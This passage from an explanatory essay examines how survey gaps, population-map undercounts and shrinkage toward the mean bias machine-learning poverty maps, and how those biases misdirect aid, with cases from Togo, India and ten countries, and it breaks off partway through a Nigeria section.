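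According to the DHS Program, USAID's support for its surveys ended in February 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029. Our World in Data reports that surveys were under way in 23 countries, and that in ten of them the data had been collected but not fully analysed. Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee, counts 25 countries with surveys in progress and about 60 planned surveys affected in all.

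In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF $39 million over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. ICF reopened the data archive to new users and restarted some surveys. Abdel Ghany reports that the emergency money pays to complete surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, and ICF has stopped training national statistical offices. Other surveys depend on funding from governments or donors such as the World Bank. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that some governments have found the money and others have delayed their surveys.

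ICF counted 16 ongoing Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) in February 2026. By 6 May there were 15, and the DHS Program had released six new datasets in the previous six months, according to *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) by PRB, an American population research organisation. The programme calls a survey ongoing once staff have started to design its questionnaire, so interviewers in some of the 15 countries may not have visited anyone yet. In mid-2026 the programme's home page listed ten datasets due within six months, including new surveys of Nigeria and Togo, which have both used poverty maps to direct aid.

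The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and nobody has agreed to pay for the programme after that. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term options in March 2027. At the meeting PRB describes, Mark Mather of PRB warned that if each country has to run its own surveys, those with more resources will continue and others will fall behind. Mapmakers would then have the oldest training data for the countries with the weakest statistical offices.

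### People who lived where reservoirs are now

Poverty maps also need a population count for each grid cell, which surveys don't supply. Mapmakers take these counts from gridded population data, whose producers divide census totals for districts or smaller units among the cells. Some producers spread people evenly, while others use information such as roads, night-time lights and land cover to estimate where people live. The results are difficult to check because the best count of a rural area is usually the census the producers started with.

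Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, found an independent population count in dam resettlement records. Everyone living in the area has to move before a reservoir fills, and national dam authorities report how many people they resettled. Most of these figures come from ground surveys during planning and construction.

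The researchers used 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, covering 22,489 square kilometres in total. They chose reservoirs larger than one square kilometre, completed in 1980 or later, in places with fewer than 1,500 people per square kilometre. They laid each reservoir's outline over five population maps for a year five to nine years before the dam's completion, when most residents should still have been there, and added up the people each map placed inside it. The outlines were on average 18.8% smaller than the true reservoirs, so the researchers multiplied each map's count by 1.23.

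Each map's bias was its total count over all its sites minus the number of people resettled, divided by the number resettled. All five maps' totals were far too low.

| Population map | Cell width | Difference from the number resettled |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | 100 m | −53% |
| Gridded Population of the World (GWP) | 1 km | −65% |
| Global Rural-Urban Mapping Project (GRUMP) | 1 km | −67% |
| LandScan | 1 km | −68% |
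| GHS-POP | 100 m | −84% |

GHS-POP gave the lowest figure at all 33 sites that the five maps had in common, and it counted almost no one in several places from which authorities had moved more than 1,000 people. GHS-POP puts people only where satellites detect buildings, and an earlier test found that its building layer detected only about 4% of rural buildings. The five maps were no more accurate in richer countries than in poorer ones.

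These percentages describe maps for 1975 to 2010, not today's. WorldPop's shortfall shrank from about 80% for 2000 to about 32% for 2010, although the other four maps showed no clear trend. The sites are also not a representative sample of rural areas. China has 203 of the 307, though leaving them out gave very similar results, and many of the other countries have only one or two. The calculation compares totals across all sites, so a few very large resettlements can dominate the result. The resettlement figures may also be estimates. Láng-Ritter and colleagues point out that dam authorities have a motive to report too few people, which would make the true gap larger.

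The cause is less certain. Láng-Ritter and colleagues think census data are probably the main problem, since all five maps use them and all are too low. They mention that Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population, and they ask whether the usual estimate of the world's population, about eight billion, is also too low.

But the census gaps that Thomson, Leasure and colleagues collected are far too small to explain this. The censuses missed 7% of rural people on average and 13% at most. Follow-up surveys can overlook the same remote households as the census, so the true figures may be higher, but they seem unlikely to reach 50% or more.

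All five maps also divide census totals among cells, which could produce a large error by itself. Suppose a census area of 100 square kilometres has 5,000 people, and 4,000 of them live on 10 square kilometres of valley floor beside a river. A map that spreads everyone evenly puts only 500 people in the valley, which is 88% too few. If a dam then floods the valley, the map appears to have missed 3,500 people whom the census had counted. The better maps don't spread people evenly, but they will have a smaller error of the same kind whenever they underestimate how closely people settle along rivers. I think this accounts for a good part of the gap, though nobody has yet separated the two causes site by site.

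Whether a count missed people or a map put them in the wrong place matters for the world total, because misplaced people are still counted. It matters less for aid, because if a map shows only half of a village's people, any calculation that uses the map will understate the village's population either way.

### Slums

Population maps of cities have a similar problem. Thomson, Leasure and colleagues wanted to test the accuracy of WorldPop's method for single grid cells, but no poor country publishes a count detailed enough to check it against, so they simulated a population for Khomas, the Namibian region that contains the capital, Windhoek. They marked buildings on satellite images and assigned them 97,667 artificial households based on census and DHS data, including 35,001 in slums.

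They then created older versions of this population by removing buildings that did not appear in images from 2011, 2006 and 2001 (or, for 2001, that looked new in images from 2004). To imitate an incomplete census, they also deleted up to 60% of households in slums and 10% elsewhere. They totalled each of the 16 resulting versions by small census areas and again by large constituencies, ran WorldPop's method on all 32 sets of totals, and compared the results with the original households.

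An old or incomplete census made surprisingly little difference to the errors, and even perfect census totals produced a poor map. In cells 300 metres wide, the map showed 353 too few people in the average slum cell when the totals came from small census areas, and 498 too few when they came from constituencies. The corresponding shortfalls in other urban cells were 187 and 165 people, while rural cells had 14 and 3 too many. In cells a kilometre wide, slum cells were short by 4,453 and 5,834 people, and rural cells by 126 and 167. Slum cells had no average shortfall only when they were 100 metres wide and the totals came from small census areas.

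The researchers attribute most of this to averaging. WorldPop's model learns how roads, lights and land cover relate to population density, but it learns from densities averaged over whole census areas. Suppose a census area has 10,000 people, half in 10 hectares of shacks and half in 90 hectares of ordinary housing. The average is 100 people per hectare, although the slum has 500. If the training data contain few densities near 500, the model won't predict one. WorldPop then scales the cell estimates to add up to the census total, which places the slum's missing residents in less crowded cells nearby.

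The simulation covers one region and one method, but comparisons with real counts lead to a similar conclusion. Thomson, Leasure and colleagues cite a study that compared nine population maps with field counts in Kenyan and Nigerian slums. WorldPop included 11% of the residents, and the best map, the High Resolution Settlement Layer, included 34%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues, however, cite a test of GHS-POP in selected urban areas that found large errors but no consistent undercount. Both findings can be true, because a map can have about the right total for a city and still put too few people in its slums.

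In 2020 WorldPop released a version that places people only in cells with buildings or other signs of settlement. This stops the method from putting people in empty desert, but that error was minor in the Namibian simulation, where only 1% to 2% of the population ended up in places where nobody lived when the cells were 300 metres wide. The larger error was in how people were divided between crowded and less crowded parts of the same city, and a map of buildings does not correct it unless the model also learns how many people live in them.

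## How does a gap in coverage become an error in the map?

People missing from a survey or a count lose aid only if their absence changes the wealth scores, population counts, list of places or accuracy test that the programme relies on. The effect on wealth scores is the hardest to see, because a model trained without any remote hamlets can still score them correctly if the visible signs of wealth are the same there as elsewhere.

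### One line for two kinds of place

Researchers train a model by choosing the settings that give the smallest average error on the surveyed clusters. A cluster's error is usually the squared difference between its predicted and surveyed wealth. If every cluster belongs to a group, such as remote or accessible places, the average is a weighted sum over the groups:

training error = Σ (α × E)

Here E is a group's average squared error and α is its share of the training clusters. An aid agency needs a map that is right for the whole country, so the sum it would want to make small is

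national error = Σ (γ × E)

where γ is the group's share of all the country's places. This notation comes from Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, a study of how the make-up of training data affects accuracy. If α and γ are equal, the two sums agree. If remote places are half the country but a tenth of the clusters, an error in a remote place counts a fifth as much in training as it should, and an error in an accessible place counts 1.8 times as much.

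Suppose a country consists of neighbourhoods of equal size, half of them remote and half accessible, meaning in or near large towns. The model's only input is built-up area, b, which has the same distribution in both halves. True wealth is 20 + 8b in accessible neighbourhoods and 10 + 8b in remote ones. The model fits a straight line to survey data from 100 clusters, 10 of which are remote.

Each extra unit of b adds 8 points in both groups, so the model gets the slope right. Training then sets the starting value, c, to minimise the error 0.9 × (c − 20)² + 0.1 × (c − 10)², which gives the weighted average of 20 and 10, or 19. The map therefore gives every neighbourhood a score of 19 + 8b, which overstates the wealth of remote places by 9 points and understates that of accessible ones by 1 point.

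| Neighbourhood | Built-up area (b) | True wealth | Mapped wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 2 | 26 | 35 |
| Accessible | 1 | 28 | 27 |

If there is money for only one of the two neighbourhoods, officials who follow the map will give it to the accessible one, even though the remote one is poorer.

The gap in survey coverage causes only part of the error. If 50 of the 100 clusters were remote, the line would be 15 + 8b, and the map would still overestimate the wealth of remote places by 5 points. So 4 of the 9 points come from the gap, and the other 5 arise because the model can't distinguish remote places from others by built-up area alone. The two neighbourhoods would also stay in the same order, because this map ranks places only by b.

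The extra 4 points do matter if the programme pays every neighbourhood below a fixed level of wealth. With a cut-off of 30, a remote neighbourhood should qualify whenever b is below 2.5. It would qualify only below 1.875 on the map from the balanced survey, and only below 1.375 on the map from the lopsided survey.

Coverage can also change how places rank once the model has an input that marks remoteness, such as distance to a road. Rolf and colleagues work out the case in which the model knows each cluster's group and fits a separate starting value for each group, which removes the systematic error and leaves only chance error. The starting value for remote places is then estimated from ten clusters, which increases the ordinary squared scatter around the line by about a tenth. With fifty clusters, the increase would be a fiftieth.

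Most real models fall between these two cases, because researchers penalize large coefficients to stop the model from fitting chance patterns. Aiken and colleagues used such a model, ridge regression, for their maps of ten countries. In the example, suppose the model has a marker for remote places, and training adds 5 times the square of the marker's coefficient to the sum of squared errors. The true gap between the groups is 10 points, and the estimated gap is 10 × S ÷ (S + 5), where S is 100 × α × (1 − α) and α is the remote share of the clusters. S is 9 with ten remote clusters and 25 with fifty.

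| Remote clusters out of 100 | Estimated gap between groups | Mapped wealth of remote place (true 26) | Mapped wealth of accessible place (true 28) | Who gets the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 29.2 | 27.6 | The accessible place |
| 50 | 8.3 | 26.8 | 27.2 | The remote place |

Here the missing clusters alone cause the money to go to the wrong place, but only when the penalty is between 2.25 and 6.25. Below that range both surveys give the right order, and above it both give the wrong one.

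All of this assumes that wealth follows a different line in remote places. If remote places also followed 20 + 8b but had less built-up area, the survey would underrepresent places with low b, but the relationship between b and wealth in its data would still be right. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A straight line fitted to accessible clusters would then fit remote ones too. A decision tree could still fail, because it gives every place in a branch the average wealth of the training clusters in that branch. If no surveyed cluster had b below 1, a hamlet with b = 0.2 and a true wealth of 21.6 would score around 28, about the same as the least built-up clusters in the survey.

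### Shrinkage, which happens even with full coverage

The 5-point error that remained with a balanced survey is an example of shrinkage toward the mean, in which predictions make poor places look richer than they are and rich places look poorer. This happens because places with different wealth can look alike from above. For places that look alike, the guess with the smallest squared error is their average wealth, which is too high for the poorest and too low for the richest.

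For a least-squares fit, the amount of shrinkage follows from a short calculation. The errors of such a fit are uncorrelated with its predictions. If they were correlated, one could stretch or squeeze the predictions a little and reduce the error, so the fit would not have been the best one. Write y for the true wealth of a place, ŷ for its prediction, and e for the error, so that y = ŷ + e. Then

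cov(ŷ, y) = cov(ŷ, ŷ) + cov(ŷ, e) = var(ŷ)

When predictions are plotted against true values, the best-fit line has a slope of cov(ŷ, y) ÷ var(y). In a least-squares fit, cov(ŷ, y) equals var(ŷ), so the slope is var(ŷ) ÷ var(y), which equals R². If the plot is roughly straight, places at a given distance from the mean are therefore predicted, on average, to be R² times that distance from it. With an R² of 0.6, villages 1.5 standard deviations below the national mean appear on the map, on average, only 0.9 standard deviations below it.

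Nothing in this calculation involves a gap in the survey. It would hold if interviewers had visited every village in the country.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the same pattern in satellite-based wealth estimates for Africa. They write each prediction as k × truth + m, where k is between 0 and 1. In survey clusters kept out of training, the model overestimated the wealth of poorer places and underestimated that of richer ones. They illustrate the cause with an image of a place whose true wealth is 80. If the model was trained on one example like it and thousands near 70, its prediction will be closer to 70.

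They also point out that a high R² does not remove the problem. They worry mainly about measuring the effects of aid. If a project raises wealth by 10 points and k is 0.6, a comparison based on the map will show a gain of 6 points.

Shrinkage, which pulls a map's estimates toward the mean, can misdirect aid when a programme uses a fixed cut-off or when the shrinkage is stronger in some places than in others. If every place shrinks by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, so a programme that pays the poorest 100 places is unaffected. Suppose two provinces have the same average wealth, but separate least-squares fits explain 60% of the variation in one and 30% in the other. Villages 1.5 below the average would appear 0.9 below it in the first province and 0.45 below it in the second, so the first province's villages would get aid before equally poor ones in the second. A fit can be weak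 because too few clusters were surveyed, so a coverage gap can increase shrinkage in the places it affects.

Aiken and colleagues found errors of this kind in all ten countries they studied, with models on average overestimating rural wealth and underestimating urban wealth. They split the places into training and test sets at random, so rural places made up about the same share of each, and a gap in rural coverage between the sets can't explain the errors. They suggest the cause may simply be bias toward the mean, because urban areas were richer on average in every country. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Machine Learning-Based Poverty Mapping*, likewise found that models tend to underestimate welfare in wealthier, urbanised economies. More advanced spatial models raised overall accuracy but barely helped the areas where the models had done worst.

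### Experiments that change who is in the sample

Researchers can isolate the effect of coverage by changing the sample and keeping the rest of the method the same. Rolf and colleagues did this in 2021 with five datasets unrelated to poverty maps, including photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, and book reviews. They divided each dataset into two groups, fixed the size of the training set, and varied one group's share of it from 0 to 100 percent.

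The error for the whole population hardly changed over the middle of the range of training shares, but it rose sharply near the ends. With the photographs, the rise came when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and with the skin lesions, when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. In the other three datasets, a small share raised the overall error less. The errors within each group changed much more than the overall error, so a stable national average error is weak evidence that a map is accurate for a small group.

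Rolf and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula for a group's error:

E ≈ σ² ÷ (n_g)^p + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

The first term shrinks as the group gets more examples (n_g), the second shrinks as the whole training set grows (n), and δ is an error that no amount of data removes. The balance between the first two terms varies by task. Almost all the improvement on the photographs came from the group's own examples, while examples from either group helped on the book reviews.

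The formula also implies that if groups differ only in size and p is 1, a group with 10% of the population should get 25% of the sample, even if the only aim is the lowest average error for everyone. This is because the first few examples from a small group reduce its error so much that they are worth more than extra examples from a large one. However, the fitted values of σ, p and the other parameters varied a lot, and Rolf and colleagues warn against drawing exact recommendations from them.

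The skin images came from several medical studies, so they also retrained the model with one study left out at a time. Accuracy on the removed study generally fell. But removing the largest study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 images and contained only benign lesions, raised the AUC on the others from 0.890 to 0.905.

In *Strategic Transferability in Poverty Map Inference*, Gaebel (2026) used data from six African countries, training poverty models on some and applying them to another. The results depended strongly on how similar the countries were, and adding data from dissimilar ones often made the estimates worse. So a remote region may gain nothing from a larger national survey if the added clusters are all in the capital.

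The number of labels is a poor guide to a map's quality unless one also knows where the labels came from. In *Mapping on a Budget*, Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested this with satellite-based maps of population density in the United States. They drew training sets at random, in clusters, or mostly from cities and other convenient places. The rank correlation between sample size and accuracy was 0.96 among the random samples but only 0.38 across all the samples. A measure that accounted for both sample size and how well the sample covered different types of land had a correlation of 0.54 across all the samples.

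Leaving a group out of the training data doesn't always make a model less accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%, for many ways of dividing images and text comments into groups. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in X-rays was equally accurate for old patients whether or not it had trained on any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on no images from that source. Neither a group's share of the original data nor the model's initial error on that group reliably predicted which groups would be hurt.

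The predictor was the distance between the groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which the model turns each image. This distance is measured between members of the two groups with the same correct answer. In the two-line example, an accessible neighbourhood with a wealth of 26 has b = 0.75, while a remote one with the same wealth has b = 2. The model receives different inputs for the same correct answer, so it needs examples of both. Alloula and colleagues prove that if the representation is fixed and the distance is at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the mix of the training data can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

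These studies tested only yes-or-no classification, and none measured the distance between remote and accessible places at the same level of wealth. Aiken and colleagues found that satellite image features clearly separate urban from rural places, even before anyone fits a wealth model to them. Poverty maps are therefore likely, though far from certain, to be among the cases where leaving a group out does harm.

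Sibilla, Voukelatou and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys*, using eight household surveys from six countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria and Yemen. They kept a small part of each survey, trained a generative model on it, and used the model to generate artificial households for the places they had removed. The model drew on travel time to markets, the local environment and, where available, the Relative Wealth Index. In one experiment, they trained the model only on urban households.

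The team measured how far the distribution of the artificial households was from the real one in each region. Across all outcomes, including diet and vitamin intake, sampling only urban households made no significant difference to this error. For wealth, income or spending, education and living space, it significantly increased the model's error (p = 0.030). The error of a simpler method, which redrew households from the sample, did not rise significantly (p = 0.062), but the two results are too close to show that the model was affected more. The model clearly beat the simpler method on these outcomes when the sample was balanced, but its lead was no longer significant when the sample included only urban households (p = 0.072).

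The experiment probably understates the harm, because the makers of the Relative Wealth Index trained it on rural clusters as well as urban ones, so some rural information reached the model through its inputs. Sibilla and colleagues also assume that the relationship between a place's features and its households' outcomes is the same throughout a country. They say the next step is a test that leaves out whole regions.

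In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) studied Sri Lanka, where they had an asset index from the 2012 census for all 13,985 of the country's smallest administrative units. They trained a model on eight of the nine provinces and used it to find the poorest quarter of units in the ninth. It found 94% of those units when the ninth was Western Province and 81% when it was Southern Province, but only 58% for Uva and 46% for Northern Province, which armed conflict had affected. Random selection would have found 25%.

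Some provinces may be hard to map even with local training data, so leaving out Northern Province may not fully explain its low score. But the test shows that a model with a good national score can miss more than half of the poorest places in a region missing from its training data.

### Too few heads, too little money

Errors in population counts affect payments even if the wealth map is perfect. Suppose two equally poor districts each have 100,000 residents, and a government divides $1.47 million between them in proportion to their counted population. Accurate counts would give each resident $7.35. Now suppose one district's count is only 47,000, the same 53% shortfall as WorldPop's total at the reservoir sites. That district would receive $470,000, or $4.70 per resident, while the other would receive $1 million, or $10 per resident.

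| District | Real residents | Counted residents | Payment to district | Payment per real resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercounted | 100,000 | 47,000 | $470,000 | $4.70 |
| Fully counted | 100,000 | 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |

The government pays $10 for each person counted, so the amount per actual resident is $10 times the district's counted population divided by its actual population. Residents of the undercounted district each lose $2.65, and residents of the other district each gain the same amount.

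An undercount can also lower a district's priority if officials rank districts by the number of poor people. A district of 100,000 with a poverty rate of 40% has 40,000 poor residents. If only 47,000 of its people are counted, it appears to have 18,800 poor residents and ranks below a fully counted district of the same size with a poverty rate of 20%.

If the programme instead promises $10 to everyone in the chosen districts, officials will budget $470,000 for a district that needs $1 million, and the programme will run short of money. Togo could have run short in this way if it had relied on the lower of its two population estimates.

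Measures of ranking accuracy don't capture any of this. Algama and colleagues note that their scores weight every administrative unit equally, whatever its population, and that a real programme would also have to allow for population and cost.

### Places without a score, and tests that leave them out

An unlisted village gets no score, so it cannot be selected for aid. Suppose a country has 1,000 villages and enough money to help the poorest 100, but 20 of those 100 are unlisted. Even a perfect model would select the other 80 and then the next 20 poorest villages on the list, for a recall of 80%.

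If officials choose wards instead of villages, the people of an unlisted village can still get aid when their ward qualifies. But the village's poverty doesn't count toward the ward's score. The ward from the first section has 900 people in a cell at −0.5 and 100 in a cell at +1.5, so its score is −0.3. If the cell with 900 people were missing, the score would be +1.5, and those 900 poorer people would probably get nothing.

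Researchers who checked the 1,000-village map only against listed villages would find that it had chosen exactly the right 100, a recall of 100%. Gaps in the survey can also make a map look more accurate than it is. In the two-line example, suppose that differences in built-up area give wealth a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. If one in ten test clusters is remote, as in the training data, the map 19 + 8b explains 92% of the variation in wealth. Across the country, where half the neighbourhoods are remote, it explains 67%. If the test had no remote clusters, the map would explain 99%.

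Random test splits put test places next to training ones, which makes a map look more accurate than it is, even where the data are complete. In Sri Lanka, the model that Algama and colleagues trained identified 87.0% of the poorest quarter of units in a random split, but only 82.9% when they set aside whole districts' worth of neighbouring units.

A larger survey would help only if it reached the missing places, and a sparse survey cannot show where to add interviews. Togo's agriculture ministry, for example, surveys just 2,000 households a year, in clusters, and wants to use them to train a national satellite map. Those households are too few and too clustered to show which sampling plan would produce the best map, so Betti and colleagues had to compare plans using a different dataset, with soil measurements from 23,683 points across the country.

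## Who gains and who loses when aid follows these maps?

In their 2023 study of satellite maps, Aiken and colleagues made a poverty map for each of ten countries, used it to simulate giving out aid, and compared the result with an allocation based on the survey data.

In seven of the countries, a place was a DHS survey cluster. For Mexico the team used municipalities, for India groups of neighbouring villages, and for the United States the areas for which the Census Bureau publishes survey data. They described each place with 4,000 numbers computed from 2019 satellite images. The network that produced those numbers had random settings, so only the ridge regression was trained. In each country the team trained the model on a random 75% of the places and predicted wealth in the other 25%, repeating this 100 times with a new random split each time.

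### Better at telling town from country than village from village

The national rank correlations looked good, at 0.71 to 0.83. They fell to between 0.51 and 0.74 among urban places alone, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural correlations was more than 0.09 below the national one. The maps ranked rural places less accurately than urban ones in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban places less accurately in the other seven countries.

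Much of the maps' national accuracy probably comes from distinguishing towns from the generally poorer countryside. In Honduras, the full wealth map had a rank correlation of 0.82 with surveyed wealth, and ranking places only by how urban they looked from above still gave 0.75. India was an exception, with 0.74 for the wealth map and 0.26 for urban appearance alone.

This matters for the many programmes that work only in towns or only in the countryside. The maps identified 54% to 71% of the poorest fifth of all places in a country, 38% to 73% of the poorest fifth of rural places, and 46% to 65% of the poorest fifth of urban places. Random selection would identify about 20% in each case.

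### How the aid shifts

The team also calculated what share of the places chosen in the national programme were rural. The table compares that share with the one the survey data would have given. The last column is the rank correlation between a place's wealth and whether it is urban.

| Country | Rural share of aid by survey (%) | Rural share of aid by map (%) | Shift (points) | Link between wealth and being urban |
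|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4 | 92.4 | −4.9 | 0.77 |
| Colombia | 88.9 | 84.7 | −4.2 | 0.72 |
| Honduras | 99.7 | 96.3 | −3.5 | 0.75 |
| Kenya | 90.9 | 87.6 | −3.3 | 0.60 |
| Nigeria | 93.1 | 90.7 | −2.4 | 0.58 |
| Mexico | 90.2 | 88.5 | −1.7 | 0.51 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 96.5 | −1.3 | 0.72 |
| India | 100.0 | 99.3 | −0.7 | 0.30 |
| United States | 50.0 | 52.1 | +2.1 | 0.28 |
| Philippines | 90.3 | 93.6 | +3.3 | 0.53 |

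The shifts come from unrounded figures. Rural areas got too little in eight countries and too much in two.

The paper gives two accounts of Nigeria that seem to conflict. One passage lists it with the Philippines and the United States as a country where the map makes rural places look too poor relative to urban ones, which should bring the rural places extra aid. A later passage lists it among the countries where rural areas get too little aid, and the appendix figures support this. Both could be right, since the first passage is about the average rank of all places and the second is only about the poorest fifth.

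A shift of a few percentage points in aid can matter much more to one group than to another. In Peru, rural areas lost about a twentieth of the aid they should have had. In the Philippines, urban areas should have had 9.7% of the aid but got 6.4%, a loss of a third. Of all the groups in the ten countries, the urban poor of the Philippines lost the largest share of the aid they should have had.

Most of the mistakes, though, happened within the countryside. Even the best national map missed 29% of the poorest fifth of places, so in every country at least 29% of the places chosen weren't in that fifth. In Peru, only 7.6% of the chosen places were urban, so at least a fifth must have been rural places that weren't poor enough, and they received money that should have gone to poorer rural places. Comparing urban and rural totals doesn't show these mistakes.

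### Two causes that pull in opposite directions

One explanation Aiken and colleagues offer for the shifts is shrinkage toward the mean, which makes rural places look richer and urban places look poorer, so some urban places are wrongly placed in the poorest fifth. In Honduras nearly all of the truly poorest places are rural, so errors can move aid from the countryside to towns but almost none in the other direction.

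The second explanation is that the model has mostly learned to score built-up places as rich. It then overestimates the wealth of a poor urban district because its buildings are dense, and the aid goes to a rural place instead.

To separate the two effects, the team added random errors to the surveyed wealth that were as large on average as the map's errors, then chose the poorest fifth again. In most countries these errors hurt rural areas more than the satellite map did, which suggests that something in the map partly offset the first effect. The map gave rural areas in the Philippines and the United States extra aid, whereas random errors would have reduced their aid.

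The direct evidence for each cause is weaker. If shrinkage takes aid from the countryside, rural areas should lose more in the runs where predictions shrank more. The correlation had the expected sign in all ten countries, but it was no stronger than −0.13 in any country except Kenya, where it was −0.31. A similar check of the second cause gave a correlation of 0.47 in the United States and at most 0.19 elsewhere. With 100 runs, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

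The second explanation also implies that rural areas should gain aid wherever wealth and urban life are only loosely linked, but the results in the table do not fit this. The link is nearly as loose in India as in the United States, and slightly looser in Mexico than in the Philippines, yet rural areas lost aid in both India and Mexico. India may not be a fair test, because practically all of its poorest places are rural and a gain was impossible, but this limitation does not apply to Mexico.

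The training and test sets were random draws from the same well-covered survey, so these shifts reflect the bias that remains when the reference data are as good as the survey can make them, not gaps in coverage. The test also excludes every place the survey left out. If the survey had missed remote villages that look richer from above than they are, the real rural losses would be larger than the table shows.

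### Equally poor villages with different scores

The Indian figures in the table compare urban and rural areas, but people can also lose out because of the group they belong to. In *Under the Radar*, Kondmann and Zhu (2021) studied two groups that India's constitution protects from discrimination: the scheduled castes, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, and the scheduled tribes, who are indigenous peoples.

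Their data covered 525,255 villages, nearly all of India's, so missing villages can't explain much of what they found. They predicted each village's poverty rate from its brightness at night and its coordinates, using a linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained the models on 20 of India's 36 states and territories and tested them on the rest.

Next they matched each village with an above-median share of scheduled-tribe residents to a village from the other half that was almost identical in location, poverty, electricity supply and population. They did the same for scheduled castes. Matching on poverty removes most of the effect of shrinkage, because the estimates for two equally poor villages should shrink by about the same amount.

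| Villages with many residents from | Error in predicted poverty rate compared with matched villages, linear model | Same, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tribes | +1.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Scheduled castes | −0.3 points | −0.4 points |

A programme that followed these predictions would put tribal villages slightly ahead of equally poor villages and scheduled-caste villages slightly behind. Kondmann and Zhu suggest that tribal villages may be darker at night because governments have invested less in them. If so, past neglect would raise their priority for aid. Scheduled castes live in most villages, often in crowded areas, where light from brighter neighbours may spill over and make their villages look better off. Kondmann and Zhu did not test either idea.

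These differences are small compared with the models' ordinary errors. The better model explained only 32% of the variation in poverty, which leaves a typical error of roughly 18 points for a single village. However, random errors partly cancel out over thousands of villages, while bias in the estimates for a group does not. Researchers also estimated the poverty rates themselves from government data on household assets, so part of the difference could come from how they converted assets into consumption.

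Ru and colleagues examined places in East Africa that no survey had reached, where coverage does matter. Their models overestimated welfare in poor regions, in rural areas and in local economies that depended on a single sector. A village that depends entirely on one crop would therefore get too low a priority for aid. Ru and colleagues want both more representative training data and better satellite measures of rural life, which implies that they don't expect either to be enough alone.

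### Togo

Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, paid some people because a satellite map had made them eligible. Its first phase, which began in April 2020, did not use a map. The government paid people in and around the capital, Lomé, whose entry in the voter registry listed an informal occupation, such as hairdresser or taxi driver. About 510,000 people received roughly US$20 a month in this phase.

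When Togo's government wanted to extend Novissi to the rural poor, it had a 2017 survey map of the country's 40 prefectures but nothing recent for the 397 cantons, so it used the Relative Wealth Index to choose the 100 cantons where people could apply. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the algorithm behind the map treats metal roofs and good roads as signs of wealth, and certain kinds of terrain and weather as signs of poverty. Aiken and colleagues, who evaluated the programme, write that the model was trained on surveys from neighbouring countries, so the map of Togo was an extrapolation.

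To test the phone-based model used in the second stage, the researchers surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers whose phone use placed them in the 100 cantons. They did the survey in September 2020 and had no time to measure consumption, so they estimated it with a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from a few questions about its members, home and possessions. They then worked out whom each method would have chosen if 29% of people could be paid, and how many of the poorest 29% it would have reached.

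The phone model reached 47%, the prefecture map 39%, the satellite map of cantons 33% and a lottery 30%. The original rule, which favoured informal workers, reached 22%, worse than the lottery, because many of the rural poor are farmers.

*Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) describes this result as 47% for machine learning against 33% for geographic targeting, but the 33% is a machine-learning result too. It is what the satellite map would have achieved if the government had also used it to choose people within the 100 cantons, and it was only three percentage points better than a lottery.

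This result makes the canton map look worse than it is. The same map had already picked the 100 poorest cantons, so the remaining differences between them were small. Many respondents were also unsure which canton they lived in. The formula that defined who was poor used the prefecture as an input, which gave the prefecture map an unfair advantage. In a simulated national programme, judged by a 2018–19 survey of actual consumption, the canton map reached 48% of the poorest 29%, compared with 45% for the prefecture map, 50% for the phone model and 29% for a lottery.

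The phone survey could not test the choice of the 100 cantons because it sampled only people thought to live in them. If the map wrongly left out a poor canton, its residents are counted in neither the 47% nor the 53% whom the phone model missed.

People without phones are also missing from these figures. In the 2018–19 survey, 15% of people lived in a household with no phone. In rural areas 23% of households had none, and 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, while those that gave one consumed $2.56. This gap in the data therefore affects poorer people, but it results from the decision to pay by phone as much as from the model.

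Some people missed out because of errors in the model, and others because they never tried to sign up or tried and failed. About 40% of registered voters in the 100 eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The phone model selected 61% of the poorest people who signed up. If the poorest signed up at the same rate as everyone else, only about 18% of the poorest voters in those cantons were paid.

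Old data would have removed much of the phone model's advantage. When the team used survey and phone data about 18 months out of date, the share of chosen people who were among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic targeting.

### Nigeria

Nigeria had a stronger case for a map, because the government's poverty figures were available only by state. To see what the map added, Smythe and Blumenstock built the best ward-level alternative they could from the DHS. They gave each ward with interviews its surveyed average, and each remaining ward the average of its local government area or, if that had no interviews either, of the rest of the state.

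They then simulated programmes that paid everyone in the poorest wards and had enough money for 7.3 million people, equal to a tenth of the country's poor. They used a separate national survey to identify poor households.

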